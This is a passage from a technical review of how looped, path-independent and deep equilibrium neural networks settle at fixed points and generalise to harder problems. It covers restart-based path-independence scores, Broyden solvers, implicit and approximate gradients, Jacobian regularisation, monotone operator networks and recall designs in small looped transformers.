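For example, suppose the state has two components, with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Under the step u → (u + d)/2, a long run ends at d from any start, so the score is 1. Under u → u + d, K repetitions from zero end at K·d. After the swap, both problems end at (K, K), which is 45 degrees from each original final state, so the score is 0.71 for any K. A step whose result always depends on its start can therefore score well above zero. Short runs also lower the score of a path-independent step, since u → (u + d)/2 scores 0.89 after one repetition.

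Path independence could also have been measured in other ways. The Jacobian of the final state with respect to the starting state shows how much small changes in the start affect the result, but it takes a great deal of computation and doesn't cover distant starts. Euclidean distance depends on scale, so a network whose states were all twice as long would look less path independent even if it behaved the same. The swap needs only two runs per problem and tests starts that are far apart. When Anil and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with three other functions of the angle between the states, the pattern of results stayed the same.

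### Higher scores, higher accuracy

Anil and colleagues tested each network on 300 prefix-sum strings at each of five lengths, from 16 to 256 bits. They allowed 512 iterations, sixteen times the longest run in training. Networks with higher scores were more accurate at every length. When limited to the number of iterations used in training, all the networks did badly on the longer strings, so those strings need longer runs. The pattern was the same for 13×13 and 25×25 mazes.

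Path-dependent networks also showed overthinking, meaning that their accuracy fell when they ran for many iterations, even on problems of the size they were trained on. Path-independent networks did not lose accuracy in this way.

All the test runs in the prefix-sum comparison used Anderson acceleration, a solver that combines several recent states to guess the next one, although many of the networks had been trained with plain repetition. A low score could therefore reflect a poor match between network and solver. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's effect on the score needs more study. They also found that plain repetition has difficulty reaching fixed points in networks trained with Broyden's method, as one would expect if some of those fixed points are unstable.

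Three smaller experiments covered blurred handwritten digits, matrix inversion and a graph task in which the network copies the features of each edge. Low scores coincided with poor generalisation in all three. These results provide less evidence about extra computation, because it isn't clear that a blurrier digit needs more repetitions.

### Starting states chosen to cause failure

A high score shows that the network returned to the same state from the starts the researchers tried. To look for starts that led elsewhere, Anil and colleagues used an optimiser to adjust the starting state so that the final state would differ as much as possible from the original final state. They allowed up to 50 updates per problem and placed no limit on how far the start could move. They ran the search on 500 problems per network, using 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

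| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score after the search | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The contrast is stark, but the path-dependent maze solver ran for only 12 iterations, while the path-independent one ran for up to 500. Any network has less chance to recover from a bad starting state in 12 iterations. Anil and colleagues chose 12 because the path-dependent network was most accurate at that setting when they tried values up to 60. They therefore compared each network at or near its best, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of path independence from that of run length.

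The failed searches are also weaker evidence than they look. The optimiser follows the gradient of the final state with respect to the starting state. If the state converges strongly over hundreds of iterations, that gradient is close to zero and gives little guidance towards a more distant basin, even if one exists. Anil and colleagues describe the method as a local test. The swapped starts are better evidence about distant regions, although they sample only states that the network reaches on other problems.

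### Raising and lowering path independence in training

A correlation across networks could have some other cause, since networks that trained well for unrelated reasons might be both accurate and path independent. Anil and colleagues therefore took the twelve prefix-sum networks that used plain repetition and retrained them in three new ways, leaving the other settings unchanged.

The simplest change was to use random Gaussian noise as the starting state for half of the examples in each batch. The other half still started from zero because test runs start there.

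In a separate set of runs, each training pass used a new random number of repetitions, between 3 and 63 for six of the networks and between 32 and 64 for the other six. A step that gives the right answer only after a particular number of repetitions does badly under this training.

By contrast, the last change penalised the network when different starts led to final states pointing in the same direction. For each problem, they ran the network from three random starts and added the average dot product between the final states to the loss.

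Random starts and random depths both raised the scores, and accuracy improved on strings of the training length as well as on longer ones. The alignment penalty lowered both scores and accuracy, and the penalised networks stayed on the same trend line as the others.

Of the three changes, random starts provide the strongest evidence because they don't change the number of repetitions. Random depth can add a lot of computation to training, which may account for part of the gain. A range of 3 to 63 averages 33 repetitions, while half of the original networks trained with only 6. The penalty could harm accuracy directly, because it forces the network to represent one answer by several dissimilar states.

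The most surprising result came from networks trained with random starts and only six repetitions. They did poorly when run for six repetitions at test time, but with many more they reached perfect accuracy on 32-bit strings and came close to it on longer ones, especially at 64 bits. Six repetitions were evidently too few to finish the task, yet enough for the network to learn a step that finishes it when repeated. This is likely because a network that starts from noise cannot rely on a fixed sequence of operations. It can at best improve whatever state it receives, and a step that does this remains useful when the run continues. Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss probably works in a similar way.

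PI-Net, the implicit maze solver from the previous section, came out of this work. According to Knutson and colleagues, its training used both helpful changes, with a varying limit on the solver's iterations serving as random depth.

Later researchers have adopted both methods. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) added random starts to a small puzzle-solving network that had always started from the same state. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 68.6% on 30×30 mazes and from 84.8% to 86.0% on very hard Sudoku. Their measure of dependence on the start, taken over 128 random starts, fell from 28.60% to 3.73% on the mazes and from 3.58% to 0.10% on Sudoku. The maze network, which had depended more on its start, gained more accuracy, as expected from the hypothesis, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

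*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes training a language model with a random number of repetitions at each update, and attributes the model's usability at every depth to this alone. *FlyingStart* (2026) also reports path independence in a larger looped language model, Huginn, whose fixed point does not depend on its random starting state.

### Path independence without settling

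Anil and colleagues distinguish a claim about settling in a network's training runs from a claim about settling in its final test runs.

To compare training methods, they trained two maze solvers that both used Broyden's method to look for a fixed point. One used implicit gradients and the other used phantom gradients, an approximation that needs less computation. They tested both solvers on 500 mazes of each size.

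| Training gradient | Maze size | Solver limit | Residual | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 9×9 | 40 iterations | 11.83 | 0.96 | 99.96% |
| Phantom | 25×25 | 400 iterations | 0.016 | 0.99 | 99.88% |
| Implicit | 9×9 | 40 iterations | 1.4 | 0.99 | 99.99% |
| Implicit | 25×25 | 400 iterations | 0.011 | 0.99 | 100% |

The phantom-gradient network settled far better on large mazes than on the small ones it trained on, mostly because the solver limits allowed it ten times as many iterations on the large mazes. The experiment does show that a network can be far from a fixed point after a run of the length used in training, yet still be highly path independent and settle almost completely in a longer run. It is unclear what the accuracies measure. With 500 mazes, whole-maze accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so these figures must be based on something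 finer, such as pixels, or come from a larger set of mazes.

They tested a maze solver trained with plain repetition by running it for up to 200 iterations, once with plain repetition and once with Broyden's method. The residual levelled off into a repeating pattern under both methods, and they describe the outcomes as two different limit cycles. Accuracy was 99.98% with plain repetition and 99.97% with Broyden's method. The score remained 0.99 even against starting states chosen to lower it.

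The cycle under plain repetition depends only on the network, while the cycle under Broyden's method depends on both the network and the solver. The path independence score compares different starting states under one procedure, so path independence in this sense doesn't require two procedures to reach the same limit.

On some mazes, plain repetition and Broyden's method settled at the same state. On many others, plain repetition cycled but the answer was still correct, both at the training size and on larger mazes. The residuals on these cycles were 0.9% of the length of the state vector for 9×9 mazes, 0.49% for 13×13 and 1.5% for 25×25. Anil and colleagues conclude from these small residuals that the cycles are localised. That follows if the state jumps across the cycle at each repetition, as it does on a two-point cycle. But if it takes 42 repetitions to go around, like the rotation in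 Kim's small network, a residual of 1.5% corresponds to a circle with a diameter of about 20% of the vector's length.

Movement of this kind can sometimes reduce accuracy. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) ran one type of recurrent network on two tasks with inputs of increasing length. On addition, the network's answer stopped changing within about five repetitions, although its latent state never settled. On prefix sums, the latent state had the same measured stability, but accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.65 as the run continued. Measurements of the latent state during a single run could not distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. The researchers describe their test for a stable answer as a version of path independence with only one starting state, so it is not yet known whether restarting the network from other states would have distinguished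 the two cases.

### Checking a single answer by restarting

Computing the score takes a second run from another start but doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it could be used to check individual predictions. Anil and colleagues tested this on 18,000 predictions from the twelve prefix-sum networks that had trained with random starts, using 300 strings at each of the five lengths. Correct predictions tended to have high scores and wrong ones low scores, and Anil and colleagues suggest using the score as a sanity check.

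A plot of the scores against the residual showed three groups of predictions. In some runs the solver nearly reached a fixed point, and almost all of these had high scores and correct answers. In others it orbited a fixed point, and scores and accuracy were still high. In the rest it diverged, with large residuals, low scores and mostly wrong answers. The boundary between settling and orbiting was gradual.

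So on these networks the score mainly detected divergence. A residual threshold would detect it too, but the score has an advantage because the threshold would also reject many correct answers from runs that cycle. However, the test favoured the score because it used the best-performing group of networks, on a task where they usually failed by diverging and rarely by reaching a stable wrong answer.

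When a network cycles, the score can also wrongly indicate that the long-run behaviour depends on the starting state. This follows from how the score works, not from a reported experiment. Two runs can reach the same cycle but stop at different points on it. In the earlier example x → −a·tanh(x), suppose one problem has a = 1.5, another has a = 2, and both start at 0.5. After 100 repetitions both states are positive. The swapped runs also end positive after 100 more, so the score is 1. If each run instead lasts 101 repetitions, the original runs end negative and the swapped runs end positive, so the score is −1. Yet every run on a given problem reaches the same cycle, and the readout x² gives the same answer each time.

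This matters only if the cycle is wide. If two states have equal length and the distance between them is a fraction f of that length, their cosine similarity is 1 − f²/2. For f = 0.015 this is 0.9999, so a two-point cycle with the residuals that Anil and colleagues measured would have no visible effect. The similarity falls to 0.99 only when the distance reaches about 14% of the length. For wide cycles, one can compare the final state of one run with each of the last several states of the other and keep the best match. Comparing answers instead of states would also work, but it discards the information in the latent state.

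A more serious problem is that the score can be falsely reassuring. If the only attractor for a given problem is a spurious fixed point, every restart ends there and the score is 1, even though the answer is wrong. Viakhirev and colleagues found a clear case of stable failure on Sudoku. When they removed the part of their network that passes information along rows, columns and boxes, its state contracted more strongly than in any of their other variants, but it solved no puzzles. PI-Net may fail in the same way on large mazes, since its state settles on them. If it settles on the same wrong state from every start, restarting it will not expose the error.

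Restarts are more useful when a network has both correct and spurious attractors, because different starts can then lead to different answers. Huang and colleagues found such cases in hard Sudoku. They ran a network from many random starts on each puzzle, then chose an answer either by majority vote or by taking the run with the smallest residuals. Before they added random starts and noise to the training, choosing by residuals could be less accurate than voting, because some runs settled firmly on wrong answers. After that training, choosing by residuals matched or beat voting for the same number of restarts.

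## Equilibrium models: why training for a fixed point carries over

An equilibrium model is meant to settle at a fixed point, whereas a path-independent network may cycle. Knutson and colleagues tested two equilibrium models, PI-Net and IT-Net, and both settled even on mazes with more than forty times the area of the training mazes.

A network that settles on its training problems may not settle on harder ones. *JFB* (Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) gives the equation y = d + y⁵, with d between −0.5 and 0.5, as an example of one that is easy to solve by repetition. Starting from 0, repeating the step y → d + y⁵ leads to a solution for every d in that range, and at d = 0.5 it settles near 0.551. As d increases, this fixed point vanishes in a fold at about d = 0.535. At d = 0.6 the value passes 8 on the seventh repetition and then grows without limit. A network that had learned this step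 would settle on every training problem but fail on some just outside the training range.

### Solving for the fixed point

In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced the modern form of these networks, usually called DEQs, for language modelling. They had observed that the states of many weight-tied sequence models approach a fixed point as the number of layers grows, so they proposed computing that point directly.

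A DEQ looks for a state where g(u) = T(u, d) − u is zero. Newton's method would do this with the inverse Jacobian of g, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Broyden's method keeps a cheap running estimate B of that inverse and updates the state by

u → u − B·g(u).

B starts as −I, where I is the identity matrix, so the first update (at full step size) is the same as one plain repetition. After each update, the solver corrects B using the changes in u and g. It stops when g is small enough or it reaches an iteration limit.

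Broyden's method can find a fixed point that repetition moves away from, as with the step u → −1.5u + 1. The only fixed point is 0.4, but because the slope there is −1.5, repeating the step from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, each further from 0.4. Broyden's method also goes from 0 to 1, but it then uses the values of g at those two points to infer the slope of g and lands on 0.4.

Bai and colleagues saw something similar in a transformer. After twelve epochs of training, repeated self-attention layers tended to oscillate around the fixed point, while Broyden's method converged to it. On WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million words, their medium-sized DEQ matched a 16-layer transformer, with a perplexity of 24.2 against 24.3 (lower is better). It used 2.7 GB of training memory, against the transformer's 8.5 GB. But the solver made DEQs slow, and they took 2.8 times as long to train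 as an 18-layer transformer.

### The gradient at a fixed point

The memory saving comes from the way a DEQ computes its gradient. Let θ be the weights, so that u\* = T(u\*, d, θ). If θ changes slightly, u\* has to move so that the equation still holds. Differentiating both sides gives

du\*/dθ = J·du\*/dθ + ∂T/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of the step at u\*. Collecting the terms in du\*/dθ gives

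du\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹·∂T/∂θ.

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss with respect to u\* gives the training gradient. The formula does not include the intermediate states, so the computer need not store them. The DEQ also avoids inverting I − J, because it can find the one product it needs by solving a linear equation.

The step T(u) = wu + d, with weight w, has the fixed point u\* = d/(1 − w), which is 2 when w = 0.5 and d = 1. At the fixed point, the direct effect of w on the step is ∂T/∂w = u\* = 2. The factor 1/(1 − w) is also 2, so the gradient of u\* with respect to w is 2 × 2 = 4. As a check, raising w to 0.51 moves the fixed point to about 2.041, a change of about 4 × 0.01.

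When the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse (I − J)⁻¹ equals the Neumann series I + J + J² + …. The first term gives the direct effect of a change in the weights on one repetition, and each later term passes that effect through one more repetition. If the step is close to instability, the terms shrink slowly because the change keeps affecting the state for many repetitions.

### Approximate gradients

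Wu Fung and colleagues proposed Jacobian-free backpropagation, which keeps only the first term. It finds the fixed point, treats it as a constant, and differentiates one more application of the step. The table compares the resulting gradient with the exact one for the step u → wu + d, with d = 1.

| w | Fixed point | Exact gradient | First term only | First ten terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |
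| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 65.1 |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | −9.07 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −227 |

In the first two rows, where the step contracts, the first term has the right sign but is too small. A small enough update in that direction still lowers the loss. At w = 1.5 the first term has the wrong sign, so training would move the weight in the wrong direction. The exact formula is correct in all four rows, including the two where repetition diverges. It requires a fixed point and an invertible I − J, but the fixed point does not have to be stable.

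Wu Fung and colleagues prove that their approximation gives a descent direction if the step contracts and the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights is sufficiently well conditioned. The second condition becomes stricter as the contraction weakens. They did not enforce it in their experiments, but training still worked. *JFB*'s assumptions held in a recent control task. *On the Convergence of Jacobian-Free Backpropagation for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) reports that a network steering a simulated quadrotor remained contractive throughout training, and that the angle between the approximate and true gradients stayed well below 90 degrees.

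Phantom gradients, from *On Training Implicit Models* (2021), keep a few terms of the series, applied to a damped step. Damping by half, like the averaging that stopped the tanh example from cycling, makes the series in the third row of the table converge to the correct value. With a slope of 1.5, the series still diverges, because damping by half only reduces the slope to 1.25.

All these methods evaluate their formulas at the state the solver returns. If the solver stopped before reaching a fixed point, even the exact formula only approximates the gradient, possibly poorly.

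### Does the gradient make networks settle?

Equilibrium models may settle because training works only if the solver gets close to a fixed point, so the networks that train successfully should be those whose fixed points the solver can find. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) provides evidence that poor convergence disrupts training. With fewer than 30 solver iterations, the paper's language model generalised progressively worse, and with fewer than 20, its training frequently diverged.

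The best evidence that the way the gradient is computed affects the final behaviour comes from the maze solvers of Anil and colleagues. The network trained by ordinary backpropagation cycled even with Broyden's method as the solver, while those trained with implicit or phantom gradients nearly stopped changing on large mazes. The solver alone therefore does not explain the difference.

But the networks also differed in other ways. Anil and colleagues first trained their implicit maze solvers for 150 epochs by backpropagation through 32 repetitions, then for another 100 with implicit gradients. Some of the tendency to settle may therefore come from the earlier phase or the longer training. The phantom-gradient network also settled after training, although it had not fully settled during training, so close convergence in training is not essential.

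The formula is equally valid at stable and unstable fixed points, so training with a strong solver doesn't directly push plain repetition to converge. This explanation also covers only the training problems. It can explain why a DEQ settles on 9×9 mazes, but the step y → d + y⁵ shows that something else has to explain its behaviour on 59×59 mazes.

### Fixed points that become harder to find

The solver needs more iterations as training goes on, whereas it should need fewer if training reliably favoured steps that are easy to solve. Bai and colleagues saw the number of Broyden iterations rise from epoch to epoch in 2019. In 2021 they described this rise as common to all earlier work on DEQs, with some networks needing more than three times as many iterations by the end of training. The size of the Jacobian grew too. They suggest that training pushes the network towards behaving like a deeper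 one, since a fixed point that takes more iterations to reach can reflect more computation.

When the solver has an iteration limit, it approximates harder fixed points less accurately, which makes the gradient noisier. Small design changes could make their language model fail. Moving a normalisation layer from the end of the block to an earlier position made training diverge after about 25,000 steps, and removing weight normalisation made the solver fail at around 18,000.

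Their remedy, Jacobian regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + γ·‖εᵀJ‖²/n.

Here n is the number of state variables, γ sets the strength, and ε is a vector of random noise. Averaged over the noise, ‖εᵀJ‖² equals the sum of the squares of all entries of J, so the method can penalise a huge matrix without computing every entry. One noise vector per example was enough. The square root of that sum, the Frobenius norm, is at least as large as the spectral radius and can be much larger. If J is 0.5 times the identity on 10,000 variables, its spectral radius is 0.5 and its Frobenius norm is 50. The penalty therefore encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it. Bai and colleagues also estimated the spectral radius directly on validation text and found that the penalty restrained it.

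The table shows their results, with the number of solver iterations in brackets.

| Model and measure | No penalty | No penalty, stopped early | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 transformer, perplexity | 24.0 (30) | 29.2 (12) | 24.9 (12) |
| CIFAR-10 image classifier, accuracy | 93.6% (17) | 89.1% (6) | 93.1% (6) |
| Small ImageNet classifier, accuracy | 75.4% (27) | not given | 74.5% (14) |
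| Large ImageNet classifier, accuracy | 77.5% (30) | not given | 76.8% (15) |

The penalty cut the number of iterations by roughly half or more and slightly reduced accuracy. It also cut the language model's training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of a standard transformer. The design with the moved normalisation layer now trained successfully, reaching a perplexity of 24.5. Training used about 30% more memory than with an unregularised DEQ, but still much less than with a conventional deep network.

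Bai and colleagues say the penalty eases the growing instability but does not remove its cause. Because the penalty can hurt accuracy, they applied it to only a random share of updates and increased its frequency or strength as training went on. Weight decay, a more common way to keep weights small, did not help and sometimes made the instability worse. None of these experiments tested problems deliberately harder than the training problems, so they do not show whether a regularised network would reach a fixed point more often on harder ones.

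### Random starts and depths

Varying the starting state and the number of repetitions has the most experimental support of the explanations, but the experiments support a slightly different claim. The interventions of Anil and colleagues raised path independence and accuracy, but a path-independent network can still cycle instead of settling at a fixed point. If a network has to give the right answer from many starting states, its step must reduce the differences between them that affect the readout. Other differences can remain, and the network's state can keep changing.

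The shallow networks trained from mixed starting states needed longer runs to reach perfect accuracy, and they also converged in those runs. Their training used no implicit gradient, so a network can learn to converge without one.

DT-Net's progressive loss varies the starting state during training, yet the network still cycles, so such variation is not enough to prevent cycling. However, those starting states came from the network's own runs rather than from random noise, which may matter. Training otherwise identical maze solvers with and without random starts, and counting how many cycle, could settle this.

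### The same local rule on a larger maze

Neither of these explanations involves the size of the problem. A convolutional step links different sizes because it applies the same small rule at every pixel. Large mazes without loops consist of the same corridors, corners and junctions as small ones, so the rule is applied to few new local patterns. This is a plausible explanation of why a network would also settle on larger mazes, but it remains a conjecture.

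Each number in the new state depends only on a small patch of the maze and of the old state. The argument is exact if, for every possible patch, the absolute slopes of the new number with respect to the old ones add up to at most L, with L below 1. Two states that differ by at most δ at any pixel then differ by at most Lδ after one step. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels, so a step that contracts in this sense on small mazes also contracts on large ones.

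However, this kind of contraction limits how far information can travel. Suppose a change to a wall takes n repetitions to affect a distant pixel. Two runs from the same starting state, one with the original wall and one with the changed wall, agree at that pixel for the first n − 1 repetitions. By then each run is close to its fixed point, so the two fixed points can differ there by at most about 2Lⁿ⁻¹ times the initial distance. With n = 101, that factor is about 0.00005 for L = 0.9 and about 0.73 for L = 0.99. A distant wall can determine whether a cell lies on the path, so a network that solves very large mazes must contract only weakly in this sense, or not everywhere.

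Dead-end filling, the hand-written procedure from earlier, must eventually settle because it never reopens a filled cell and any maze has a finite number of cells. It settles without being a contraction, since it can pass a change along a corridor without weakening it. A learned step could settle on large mazes in a similar way, although DT-Net's does not.

The limited reach of a convolution also restricts what regularisation can achieve. Bai and colleagues point out that a step with a 5×5 receptive field cannot be expected to converge on a 1024×1024 image in six iterations. After six iterations, each pixel has received information from at most 12 pixels away in any direction. A strong enough penalty could still force convergence, but only by discarding information from farther away.

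Anil and colleagues found that normalisation layers hurt generalisation on mazes, though not on prefix sums, and left them out of their maze solvers. The maze result fits the local explanation. Group normalisation, the example they give, uses averages over the image, so a pixel's new value no longer depends only on its surroundings. But they measured accuracy, not whether the networks settled, and other effects of normalisation could explain the result.

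Implicit models can also handle problems harder than their training data without convolution. Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, built an implicit version of Mamba2, a sequence model that updates its memory linearly from one token to the next. They trained it to track the running product of a list of permutations of five objects. After training on lists of 32, the implicit model used extra iterations to handle lists of up to 128, while an ordinary 16-layer Mamba2 failed beyond 32.

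In a second experiment, 10% of the tokens were hard to track in training and 50% in testing. Training with a limit of 8 iterations was enough for the model to generalise. At test time, the model had no preset limit and iterated until it met the stopping condition. Models trained with different limits then used similar numbers of iterations, which suggests that they had learned similar procedures. Mamba2 applies the same rule at every position, so a broader version of the explanation may still hold, but information can cross the whole sequence in one iteration.

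### Designs that guarantee settling

Some designs remove the need for an explanation by restricting the weights so that every input has exactly one fixed point. The most direct restriction makes the step a contraction. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, use a looser restriction. Their step is

z → σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input and σ is a standard nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They build the matrix W from two freely trained matrices A and B:

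W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, with m > 0.

This form makes vᵀ(I − W)v at least m‖v‖² for every vector v, because AᵀA can only increase it and the terms in B cancel. With a single state variable, the condition is W ≤ 1 − m. The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so z − σ(Wz + Ux + b) increases with z and crosses zero exactly once. Since the condition depends only on W, it holds for inputs of any difficulty.

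The guarantee is that a fixed point exists, but repeatedly applying the step may not reach it. For example, W = −1.5 is allowed, and with ReLU and a constant input of 1 the step becomes z → max(0, −1.5z + 1). Its fixed point is 0.4, but repetition from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Averaging the ReLU's input with the old state at each step gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, which converges to 0.4. Winston and Kolter use two solvers with convergence guarantees. One is a damped repetition of this kind, which converges if there is enough damping. The other, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for any positive step size but requires a matrix inverse.

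In their experiments, the choice of solver strongly affected training stability. Networks of the same structure trained with Broyden's method all diverged within the first few epochs, even with 300 solver iterations, whether they used unrestricted weights or the monotone form of W. With Peaceman–Rachford splitting, the monotone networks trained stably, although the number of iterations still rose during training.

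*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) reaches a similar guarantee by showing that the fixed point minimizes a strongly convex function, which has exactly one minimum. This allows other solvers to be used, including one that takes more iterations but avoids the matrix inverse.

### The cost in expressive power

Winston and Kolter's best network classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the unrestricted DEQ in the table above. The unrestricted network had ten times as many parameters, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the restrictions.

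*Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) considers steps that contract for each input x by a factor μ(x), which can approach 1 for some inputs, and that depend smoothly enough on x. It proves that the fixed points of these steps can represent every locally Lipschitz function, meaning every function whose slope is bounded near each input, even if the slope grows without limit across the whole range of inputs.

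Their example is the function 1/x on inputs between 0 and 1. The step

y → y − η(xy − 1), with 0 < η < 1,

has 1/x as its fixed point and shrinks the error by the factor 1 − ηx. With η = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the error falls to a thousandth of its size in about 24 repetitions. At x = 0.01 this takes about 1,380. The step always settles on this range, but no fixed number of repetitions is enough for every input. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) makes the general point that the number of iterations depends on both the contraction rate and the difficulty of the input. A DEQ that reaches its solver limit on a hard problem may therefore have a perfectly good fixed point that it has not yet reached.

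A designer could instead require a single contraction factor for all inputs, say 0.9. With η = 0.5, this step would meet that requirement only for x ≥ 0.2, which excludes the steep part of the function. More generally, if a small change in the input changes the result of one step by at most K times as much, a uniform factor μ limits the slope of the fixed point to K/(1 − μ). Liu and colleagues conclude that designs with a uniform bound on this slope gain robustness but lose expressive power. They recommend building knowledge of the task into the step instead.

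So requiring the step to be a contraction for each problem separately need not reduce what an implicit network can represent, but requiring the same margin for all problems can. The theorem shows that a suitable step exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In applications to image reconstruction, scientific computing and operations research, Liu and colleagues found that their trained steps converged without enforced contraction. Each step's architecture was designed for its task, so the result may not extend to a generic maze solver.

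Contraction for each input also guarantees convergence only for the inputs where it holds. At x = 0, the step for 1/x adds η at every repetition, so the estimate grows without bound. For negative x, the error grows at every repetition.

### Settled and wrong

A network that is guaranteed to settle can still give the wrong answer. Winston and Kolter's best network has exactly one fixed point for every image, yet it misclassified about one test image in nine. The solver's residual can indicate how close the state is to that fixed point, but it does not indicate whether the readout gives the right label.

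The restart test from the previous section also cannot find such errors in a monotone network, because every restart that converges ends at the same fixed point.

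## Small looped transformers: which designs have usable fixed points

Looped transformers usually have no solver to find a fixed point and no weight constraints to guarantee that exactly one exists. Whether they settle, and whether the settled state is useful, depends on design choices such as where the problem enters the loop and where the network normalises its state. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Asher Labovich compared these choices, first by analysing the Jacobian at a fixed point and then by training small networks on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums.

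Labovich looks for three properties. Local attractivity means that the fixed point attracts nearby states, which it does when the spectral radius of the Jacobian there is below 1. Input-dependence means that the fixed point moves smoothly when the problem changes. Geometry means that both of these hold over a broad region of the network's possible weights, so that training doesn't have to find a narrow range of them.

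The networks repeat a single transformer layer with about a million weights. They ran for up to 30 loops in training, which used the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues, and for 500 loops in testing. For prefix sums, the strings were 32 bits long in training and 512 in testing. Sudoku difficulty was measured by how many times a standard solver has to backtrack. Training puzzles came from the easier 80% and test puzzles from the hardest 20%. For chess, the networks had to find the best move in puzzles rated below 1,600 in training and between 1,600 and 2,000 in testing. An answer counted only if all of it was right.

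### A fixed menu of resting states

A network without recall receives the problem only as its starting state and then repeats u → T(u). Its fixed points solve T(u) − u = 0. For a state of n numbers, these are n equations in n unknowns, which normally have isolated solutions. They have a continuum of solutions only in special cases, such as T(u) = u, where every state is a fixed point.

Labovich makes this precise with a theorem from differential topology. If, at every fixed point, small changes to the state and the weights together can move T(u) − u in any direction, then for almost all weights the fixed points are isolated and therefore countable. There are finitely many if the states stay within a closed, bounded region. The condition on T(u) − u holds when the step adds a freely adjustable constant to each number in the state. Labovich also proves it for a linear step on several tokens,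 but only if there are no more tokens than numbers per token. This excludes the 512-bit strings, which have 256 numbers per token. For real transformers, the condition remains an assumption.

For example, the step x → tanh(2x) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.957. The weights determine these points, and the input, used as the starting value, only selects which one the iteration reaches. Every positive start leads to 0.957, so two problems encoded as 0.1 and 0.9 end in the same state.

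The input's remaining influence then fades. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the final state to the starting state is the product of the Jacobians at each step. Near an attracting fixed point, these are close to J, the Jacobian at that point, so the product shrinks exponentially when J's spectral radius is below 1. In the example, the slope at 0.957 is about 0.166, so ten more repetitions reduce the input's influence by a factor of about 60 million. If the spectral radius is above 1, the influence can persist, but almost every nearby state eventually moves away. At exactly 1, convergence is slower than exponential. As an eigenvalue approaches +1, the fixed point also becomes extremely sensitive to the weights, which makes training unstable.

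However, the answers to these tasks are discrete, so a fixed set of attracting states could in principle be enough. Applying x → tanh(2x) separately to 512 numbers gives 2⁵¹² attracting states, one for every possible output string, so the theorem does not prevent a network without recall from storing every answer. Reaching the right one is harder, because the network cannot access the input again to correct a mistake. In Labovich's prefix-sum networks, each position attends to a window of only five positions, so the first bit takes more than 100 loops to affect the last output.

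Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, provide evidence that a looped transformer can work when all problems share the same set of fixed points and the input only sets the starting state. They trained looped transformers to add four-digit numbers, using an update step that, as written in the paper, has no input injection. With ordinary training and normalisation after each update, the state stayed bounded but settled where the answers were poor. After they added a penalty on the spectral radius and varied the number of loops in training, the state settled at a fixed point and accuracy stayed at 100% however long the network ran. However, the test sums were no longer than the training sums.

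Labovich's networks without recall did badly on harder problems. The best design solved 95% of new 32-bit strings, but none of these designs solved any 512-bit strings. A string counts as solved only if every bit is right, so a network that got each bit right 99% of the time, independently, would solve only 0.6% of 512-bit strings. Even by this measure, the best networks with recall solved nearly all of them.

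### Two ways to bring the problem back

Recall gives each problem d its own step, and therefore its own fixed points. Without recall, a run might start at x = d and repeat the step x → x/2. After 30 repetitions, raising d by 1 changes the state by only about a billionth. With recall, the step could be x → x/2 + d, which converges to 2d, so raising d by 1 moves the fixed point by 2. Labovich proves more generally that if a run converges to a fixed point with spectral radius below 1, the state's sensitivity to the problem converges to the fixed point's sensitivity to the problem. The implicit gradient formula from the previous section gives this limit, with the problem in place of the weights.

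The problem can enter a transformer layer in different places. The layer has two sublayers, attention and a small feed-forward network, and each adds an update to its input. The route that carries the input past the sublayer unchanged is the residual path. Labovich mixes the state and the problem linearly, g = Au + Bd, where A and B are trained matrices. In external recall, the mixture replaces the state before the first sublayer:

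z = g + h(g),

where h is the update. Most recall networks, including DT-Net, use this design. In internal recall, which Labovich introduces, the old state stays on the residual path and the mixture affects only the update:

z = u + h(g).

The second sublayer then works on z, and internal recall mixes the problem in again there.

Suppose the state is one number and the loop has one sublayer. Let a be the slope of g with respect to the old state and b the slope of the update. The slope of the whole loop is then a(1 + b) for external recall and 1 + ab for internal recall. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, these are 0.55 and 1.05, so external recall is stable and internal recall is unstable with the same small update. Internal recall is stable only when ab lies between −2 and 0, so the update must always counteract a disturbance. External recall can be stable with b of either sign when a is small, but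 not when a is large. At a = 2, it needs b between −1.5 and −0.5, while internal recall needs b between −1 and 0.

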